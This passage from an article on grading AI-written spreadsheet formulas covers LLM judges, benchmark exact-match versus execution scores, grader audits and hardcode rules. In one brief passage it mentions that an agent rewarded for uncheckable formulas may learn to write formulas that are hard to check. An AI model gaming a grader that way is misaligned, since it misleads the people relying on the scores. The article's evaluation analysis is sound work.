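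The experts also planted errors in correct workbooks. The judge caught all six wrong ranges, all five hardcoded values and all seven unhandled divisions by zero. It missed two of the four color scheme errors and the two wrong relative references mentioned earlier, which a program can catch by filling the formula down.

For a single pair of formulas, a judge would be more useful if the grader asked it for an input that makes their results differ, as well as a verdict. The grader can check that input by recalculating both workbooks, as it would for an input from a solver. If the results differ and the task allows the input, the formulas are different, even if the judge is generally unreliable. For the four-quarter sum with the window off by one, the judge could propose doubling the earnings in a quarter that only one of the windows includes, which would change only one of the sums.

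A judge's claim that two formulas are equivalent is harder to check. The grader can try more inputs, but if the formulas agree on all of them, it still has only the model's opinion and some matching results.

Singha, Aboah Boateng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs*, combined running formulas with a judge to build FoRepBench, a collection of broken formulas and their repairs. GPT-4o wrote the examples, and a program kept those in which the broken formula produced the intended error and the repaired one ran without an error. A model then judged whether each repair did what the imagined user wanted. Of the 1,095 examples that passed the first check, 618 (56%) passed the second.

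A formula that runs may therefore still be wrong, as the paper's tests of repair systems also suggest. GPT-4.1 repaired 96% of the FoRepBench formulas to run without an error, but only 80% of its repairs gave the expected result. On 59 harder examples from a user forum, the figures were 65% and 41%.

The judge agreed with two members of the research team less than they agreed with each other. The two members checked 24 examples, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with each of them was 0.42, although the paper's conclusion gives 0.25. These figures are all imprecise because there were so few examples.

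In one example, a column of unit prices contained the word "Three". The judge accepted the example because the repair was logically consistent, but both people rejected it because the table was unrealistic. The main lesson for formula grading is that a judge may accept or reject a formula because of data that will never occur if it doesn't know which inputs the task allows.

These judges follow fixed instructions. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) changes the judge's instructions as the agent improves, because a stronger agent's mistakes are harder to spot. In each round, the agent attempts some tasks, and the judge gives each attempt a score and a written critique. Another model then revises the judge's instructions in odd rounds and the agent's in even rounds.

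This model revises the grader by comparing the grader's reports with the files the agent produced. It looks for ways to improve how the grader sets its criteria, checks files, supports its claims with evidence and calibrates its scores. It must keep each change small and avoid rules that fit only one task. On four benchmarks, including SpreadsheetBench, both the agent and the grader improved, and the agent did better than it did under methods with a fixed grader.

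The revisions don't use reference answers, so the method could suit tasks that have no answer key. But an agent and a grader that learn mainly from each other could end up sharing a mistake. Gao and colleagues choose the best versions using a separate set of labelled tasks, which gives some protection, though they report similar results without it. When there is a key, its author could use the same process to find gaps in the grader's instructions. Those instructions should stay fixed while the grader compares agents, or a later agent may score differently only because the standard has changed.

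### Equivalent, different or undecided

A grader that uses all these methods needs three verdicts. The verdict is "equivalent" if the grader has a proof that the two formulas are equivalent on the stated domain, "different" if it has an allowed input for which they give different results, and "undecided" otherwise.

| What the grader has found | Verdict |
|---|---|
| the same canonical form, from rules that are valid on the domain | equivalent |
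| a solver's proof, or agreement on every allowed input | equivalent |
| different results for an allowed input, after recalculating both workbooks | different |
| a difference described by a judge and confirmed by recalculation | different |
| a difference described by a judge that no test confirms | undecided |
| different input cells, but the same results in every test | undecided |
| the same results in every test, without a proof | undecided |
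| a solver that ran out of time | undecided |

When a pair is marked different, the report should include an input on which the formulas differ and both results. For the bulk-order formulas, it would show that with 100 units the key returns "bulk" and the agent's formula returns "single". The agent's developer can check this in seconds and object if the key is wrong.

For an undecided pair, the grader should first try more inputs near the constants in the formulas and at the ends of the allowed ranges. The next step depends on what the marks are for. If someone will use the workbook to send invoices, a person should read the formula. In a benchmark with thousands of formulas, it may be enough to accept pairs that pass a stated set of tests, as long as the results show how many marks were based only on tests.

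The benchmark can also report a range of scores. Suppose that out of 1,000 formulas, 700 are equivalent to the key, 200 are different and 100 are undecided. The agent's score is between 70% and 80%. If another agent scores between 82% and 85%, it ranks higher however the undecided pairs are decided. If the ranges overlap, reviewers can start with the undecided formulas that many agents share, since one decision settles many pairs.

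Giving half a mark to each undecided formula would keep the total near the middle of the range, but each of those marks would be wrong, because a formula is either valid or not. In training, if the grader rewards undecided formulas, an agent may learn to write formulas that are hard to check. If the grader penalizes them, the agent may learn to copy the key's style. Excluding undecided formulas from the training signal avoids both problems but leaves less training data.

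When a reviewer decides a pair, the grader should record the reason as well as the mark. A valid formula can become an accepted alternative or suggest a new rewrite rule, and a wrong one can supply a test input that catches the same mistake in other workbooks.

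## How often valid formulas are marked wrong, and when form should count

Published benchmark scores show how often a model's formula matches the answer key and how often its result does, but not how many valid formulas the grader rejected. Someone can find that number by reading the rejected formulas in a small audit, though this won't settle whether a grader should ever mark down a working formula for the way the agent wrote it.

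### Exact-match and execution scores on NL2Formula

In *NL2FORMULA*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) describe a dataset of 70,799 questions about small tables, each paired with a formula that answers it. They made most of the formulas by using rules to translate database queries into Excel. They gave each model an exact-match score, which counts formulas identical to the answer key's, and an execution score, which counts formulas that give the same result as the key's when Excel runs them on the question's table.

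Xie reports both scores on the same dataset for Formula SPIN, whose training treated equivalent formulas leniently, and for several other models. The table combines figures from the two papers. Its general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Formulas from the dataset it had seen | Exact match | Same result | Share of same results written differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fCODER-Large | training set | 70.6% | 77.1% | 8% |
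| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | training set | 68.2% | 81.1% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for longer | training set | 68.8% | 79.2% | 13% |
| Formula SPIN | training set | 74.9% | 87.1% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | ten similar examples | 21.4% | 25.2% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | none | 34.0% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | 32.4% | 61.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 33.0% | 68.2% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 34.2% | 62.0% | 45% |

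When the models had seen no examples, about half of their matching results came from formulas that an exact-match grader would reject. For models that had seen examples, the share was 8% to 16%. The most likely explanation is that the answer key has its own style, which a model can learn from examples but can't guess. An agent graded against a new answer key usually hasn't seen examples of its style.

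The gap between exact match and execution scores is widest for short formulas. In a sample of 900 Formula SPIN answers, formulas with one or two functions scored 59% on exact match and 92% on execution, while those with five or more scored 83% and 84%. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fCODER-Large and attributed it to vague questions, which a model can answer in different ways. The long answer keys also tend to follow one template, so a trained model may either reproduce the template or get the question wrong.

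### Why the gap isn't the false-rejection rate

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples uses a table of a racing driver's results over five seasons. The question asks for the lowest number of fastest laps in a season when the driver finished 5th. The key and the model's answer are:

```
=MINIFS(G2:G6,J2:J6,"5th")
=MIN(FILTER(G2:G6,J2:J6="5th"))
```

Both return 3, and the model's formula is a valid answer that exact match rejects. (If no season matched, MINIFS would return 0 and FILTER an error.) But the driver finished 5th in only one of the five seasons, so the highest, the total and the average are also 3. A model that wrote MAXIFS, SUMIFS or AVERAGEIFS would get the same credit for its result. Adding another 5th place, with 7 fastest laps, would separate them:

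| Formula | Result now | Result with the extra season |
|---|---|---|
| MINIFS, or MIN with FILTER | 3 | 3 |
| MAXIFS | 3 | 7 |
| SUMIFS | 3 | 10 |
| AVERAGEIFS | 3 | 5 |

Models do make this kind of mistake. In Xie's sample, 29% of the short formulas with wrong results involved confusion over SUM, such as adding values when the question asked for the largest. When a condition picks out a single row, a formula with the same mistake gives the right number and is counted in the gap.

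The gap therefore gives only an upper limit. Let e be the share of answers that match the key exactly, and v the share that are valid but written differently. An exact-match grader then rejects this fraction of the valid answers:

v / (e + v)

If the key is always right and every valid formula runs, v can't exceed the gap. For fCODER-Large, the gap is 6.5 points, so the false-rejection rate is at most 6.5/77.1, or 8.4%. If a quarter of the gap is accidents, that limit falls to 6.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the limit is 52%, or 44% after the same correction. The last column of the first table gives the uncorrected limit for each model.

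Even the limit depends on those two conditions. When a key is wrong or a question is ambiguous, a valid formula can return a different result from the key and fall outside the gap. A valid formula can also fall outside the gap if the testing program fails to run it.

Reading the formulas in the gap could settle the matter, but neither paper reports doing so. Zhao and colleagues sorted 200 errors by hand into four kinds of mistake, with no category for valid alternatives. Xie labelled 88 errors from the sample of 900, but counted only answers whose result differed from the key's. This excludes every formula that gets the right result in another form, and most of the false rejections should be among those.

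No published study seems to have labelled such formulas. The closest substitute is the InstructExcel experiment, where an exact-match grader would have rejected about three quarters of the GPT-4 scripts that people found acceptable.

### How to audit a grader

An audit measures both kinds of error by having experts check a sample of the grader's decisions. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers, accepting 700 and rejecting 300. Experts check 100 randomly chosen rejected answers and find that 20 are valid. They also check 100 accepted answers and find that 3 are wrong.

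If the samples are typical, 20% of the 300 rejections are valid, which makes 60 false rejections. Similarly, 3% of the 700 acceptances are wrong, which makes 21 false acceptances. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Valid | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 679 | 21 | 700 |
| Rejected | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 739 | 261 | 1,000 |

The grader has rejected 60 of 739 valid answers, or 8.1%, and accepted 21 of 261 wrong ones, or 8.0%. The 8.1% is different from the 20% in the samples, which is the share of rejected answers that are valid. An agent's developer who wants to know how much credit a correct agent loses needs the 8.1%.

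Samples of 100 leave a good deal of uncertainty. The usual standard error for a proportion p in a sample of n is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For the 20%, this is 4 percentage points. It works badly for the 3%, because two standard errors below 3% is less than zero. The Wilson interval, a standard method that copes better with small proportions, gives these 95% ranges:

| | In the sample | Likely range for the share | Errors in all 1,000 answers | Error rate |
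|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections | 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% | 40 to 87 | 6% to 11% of valid answers |
| False acceptances | 3 of 100 | 1% to 8% | 7 to 59 | 3% to 20% of wrong answers |

Each error rate is calculated with the other count fixed at its estimate. The two estimated rates are almost equal, and the data can't show which true rate is higher. The false-acceptance rate is much less certain because it is based on three answers. To reduce that uncertainty, the experts should spend their next hours reviewing acceptances.

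The experts need a written definition of "valid", including the allowed inputs, before they start. They should see the answers in mixed order and without the grader's verdicts, which could influence them. If an agent has filled one formula down 1,000 rows, the sample should count it once. Otherwise a single disputed formula could dominate the result.

Ma and colleagues did this kind of audit for SpreadsheetBench, which grades by cell values. An annotator checked GPT-4o's results on 50 questions, each with three sets of data, and found no wrong answers among the passes but judged 3.8% of the failures to be correct. In the failures illustrated in the paper, the model gave the right answer but also wrote extra content, such as additional table headers.

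Ma and colleagues conclude that the grader misclassifies only a small fraction of correct answers. But the 3.8% is a share of failures, and GPT-4o failed most of the time. They don't report the counts for this sample, but in their other tests GPT-4o passed 13% to 16% of cases. At that rate, about 20 of the 150 cases would have passed, and about 5 of the 130 failures would have been correct. The grader would then have rejected about 5 of 25 correct answers. This estimate is very rough, since the five cases would come from only two questions. The check found no errors among the passes, but with only about 20 passes, that is compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%.

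### How false rejections can change a ranking

If a grader wrongly rejects valid formulas at the same rate for every agent, all the scores fall but their order usually stays the same. The order can change when the grader rejects one agent's style more often than another's. Suppose agents A and B both give valid answers to 80% of the tasks, but A writes formulas like the key's while B tends to use other forms, and the grader rejects 15% of B's valid formulas. If the grader makes no other mistakes, A scores 80% and B scores 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. B would then rank below an agent that writes in the key's style but is right only 70% of the time.

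Adding tasks doesn't help. With 1,000 tasks, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points between A and B, so the wrong conclusion drawn from the 12-point difference would only look more certain.

An audit can correct the scores if it measures each agent separately. Let r be the share of an agent's answers that are really valid, f its false-rejection rate and a its false-acceptance rate. The agent's score s is then

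s = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)a

which rearranges to

r = (s − a) / (1 − f − a)

For B, this gives 0.68/0.85, or 80%. For the 1,000 audited answers, it raises the score from 70% to 73.9%, which matches the 739 valid answers in the table. Correcting one agent's score with another's error rates would not remove the bias.

The NL2Formula scores contain several reversals of this sort. fCODER-Large beats the Llama model with ordinary training by 2.4 points on exact match but trails it by 4 points on results, although the two papers used different programs to run the formulas. Longer training made the Llama model match the key slightly more often but give the right result less often. GPT-4o is a point ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on exact match but two points behind on results. The execution score doesn't necessarily rank the models correctly, since it also counts accidental matches, but these reversals are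 a reason to worry about choosing a model by exact match alone.

### The case for grading form

Some graders are strict on purpose. Tracelight (2026), a company that sells a spreadsheet agent, tested its agent against models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 240 modelling tasks in 80 real workbooks. The agents received partly built spreadsheet models and had to fill in an average of 980 to 4,200 cells, depending on difficulty. The test checks each cell's formula for exact correctness against the reference workbook, and a hardcoded value scores zero even if it is right. Tracelight's agent scored 75%, GPT-5.5 68% and Claude Opus 4.8 66%.

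Strict grading makes more sense here than for a blank workbook, because the finished parts of a model show how the rest should look. But this is a vendor's own test, and the report doesn't explain how the grader treats equivalent formulas. If the grader rejected an extra 9% of GPT-5.5's valid formulas, that alone would explain the model's 7-point deficit. The report gives no sign that this happened, but an audit of each agent's rejected formulas would show whether it did.

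Vocareum's *Setting up grading for Excel* describes a similar choice in a teaching platform. The platform's AI grading compares formulas rather than calculated values, so Vocareum tells teachers to put formulas in the solution file instead of typed results.

Another argument for counting form is that people have to read the workbook. Yen and colleagues fault a formula that uses a single cell to calculate a company's total expenses from its debt, interest rate, cash balance and other figures. Splitting the calculation into steps gives the same result, but they consider only the split version acceptable in professional work, because a busy manager can check each step.

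The order sheet shows the benefit on a small scale. Suppose someone types the price in row 3 as 40 instead of 4. In the key's layout, D3 shows 800 next to line totals of 50, 0 and 60, and a reader may well notice the error. If the agent puts the whole calculation in D7, the reader sees only 1,001. Poeltl and colleagues cite a costlier case from 2008, when an unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 more Lehman Brothers assets than it intended.

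A teacher may also be testing whether a student can use a particular function. In one of Liberatore's quizzes, a student found the largest number by looking through the data instead of using MAX. Some students still did this when there were 100 numbers. Checking only the answer doesn't show whether the student has learned the function.

### Deciding what counts as a hardcode

Rules against hardcoded values have the strongest case, because a hardcoded value can make a workbook wrong as soon as an input changes. But these rules are harder to state than they look. A ban on all numbers in formulas would reject the answer key's `=D6*(1+E1)` because of the 1, and would also reject dividing by 12 to turn a yearly amount into a monthly one. Allowing only small whole numbers doesn't solve the problem, since a hardcoded tax rate of 1 would then pass.

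Poeltl and colleagues explain their criterion "No hardcoded numbers in formulas" as requiring all calculations to use one coherent set of assumptions. For the order sheet, that means every formula that needs the tax rate should get it from E1, as `=D6*(1+E1)` does. `=D6*1.1` breaks this rule because it hardcodes the rate.

A grader can search for constants equal to an input, such as 0.1, but that search misses the 1.1. Changing E1 and recalculating is more reliable, and it also catches a rate the agent copied into another cell. This test works only for values that the task treats as inputs, so the task must make clear which values may change.

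Sometimes a typed answer is legitimate. Frost and colleagues designed their 2018 grader to mark hardcoded answers wrong, because the purpose of Excel is to reference cells. They made an exception for a question where students read a p-value (a measure of statistical significance) from a table that Excel had already produced. The question asked for an interpretation, so there was nothing to calculate.

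### The case against grading form

The main objection to strict grading is that tasks seldom include such rules. Someone who asks for the total with tax in D7 hasn't asked for line totals, so an agent that writes the SUMPRODUCT formula has followed the instruction. If the grader fails it for leaving D2 to D5 empty, the score depends partly on how well the agent guessed the answer key's layout.

The key's form may not be a good one. Xie inspected 500 formulas from the NL2Formula keys and judged that about 18% could be more concise or more natural. Xie also built a set of formula pairs, each with a model's answer and the key's. Where both gave the same result, GPT-4.1 chose the better one. The model's formula ranked above the key's in 29% of all the pairs. These findings rely on the judgment of one researcher and one model, but a grader that demands the key's form would have penalized the model's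 formulas in those pairs for being different.

People also disagree about what good form is. Xie lists XLOOKUP as a possible improvement on INDEX with MATCH. The older formula is better for a company that still uses Excel 2019, which doesn't have XLOOKUP.

Comparing only computed results, as the benchmark in *Back to the Future* does, avoids these penalties but lets accidental matches through.

Poeltl and colleagues answer the objection about unstated rules by giving every agent a short document of house standards, like a firm's internal guidelines. The document sets conventions on which good modelers differ, such as whether costs appear as negative numbers. The agents don't see the grading criteria. Graders can then deduct marks when an agent ignores a written convention, which is fairer than deducting them when it fails to guess an unstated one.

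### Scoring result, live formula and style separately

Much of the disagreement comes from combining several judgments into one mark. A grader can instead report separately whether the current result is correct, whether the formula is live (stays correct when the inputs change), and whether it follows the required style. The table does this for six answers in D7, assuming the house style requires calculations in visible steps. The last column shows the result PySheetGrader's `soft_formula` rule would give.

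| Answer in D7 | Right now | Right after inputs change | Style | `soft_formula` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typed 209 | yes | no | hardcode | rejects |
| `=209` | yes | no | hardcode | accepts |
| `=D6*1.1` | yes | no | tax rate hidden in the formula | accepts |
| `=D6*(1+E1)`, with row 4 missing from D6 | yes | no | visible steps | accepts |
| `=SUMPRODUCT(B2:B5,C2:C5)*(1+E1)` | yes | yes | no line totals | accepts |
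| `=D6*(1+E1)`, with the key's D6 | yes | yes | visible steps | accepts |

According to cmusv, `soft_formula` requires the cell to contain a formula but compares only its value with the key's. In the documentation's example, the key's formula is `0.1*B2`, and a student gets full credit for `0.6*B3` because both equal 0.5. The rule doesn't reject valid formulas for being written differently from the key. It does reject a typed number, but not a number entered as a formula, such as `=209`.

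Another partial solution is to list acceptable alternatives, as a teacher can in PySheetGrader's answer key. An audit can add to the list, but Frost and colleagues point out that approving alternatives one by one uses up some of the time automatic grading is supposed to save.

A list also rejects whatever its author leaves out. For the p-value question, Frost and colleagues' grader accepts "<.001" and "p < .001" but marks "less than .001" wrong, although it means the same thing.

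Their system comes closer to giving separate scores. It checks each cell for the right answer, the right source cells, the right mix of relative and absolute references, and proper formatting, and the teacher decides how many points each is worth. One student found the correct salesperson number, 74536, with a formula that contained typed values and would give wrong results when copied. The student got the points for the answer and formatting but lost those for the source cells and references. The grader writes its feedback in the cell, with the correct formula below the student's, so the student can see why they lost points.

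If a grader adds accuracy and style points together and style earns enough of them, a neat workbook with a wrong total can outscore a plain one with the right total. Yen and colleagues acknowledge that any weighting of their criteria is subjective. Poeltl and colleagues avoid this trade-off by requiring a workbook to answer every question correctly to pass, while allowing a small number of violations of the other criteria.

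They allow these violations because their judge sometimes flags valid work. With 100 criteria and a 1% chance of a false flag on each, a flawless workbook would avoid a flag only 37% of the time, if the flags are independent. Strict style rules therefore need an audit as much as formula comparisons do. Even with the allowance, the best agent passed only 16% of the tasks, partly because of wrong answers. Agents' accuracy was below 60% on tasks of medium difficulty or harder.

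The weight each score deserves depends on what the workbook is for, but when form matters, the task should state that. For the order sheet, the task could include the sentence "Calculate each line total in column D, take the tax rate from E1, and don't type in calculated numbers." An agent that then leaves column D empty has missed part of the task, and the grader can deduct marks for that while still recording that its total is correct.
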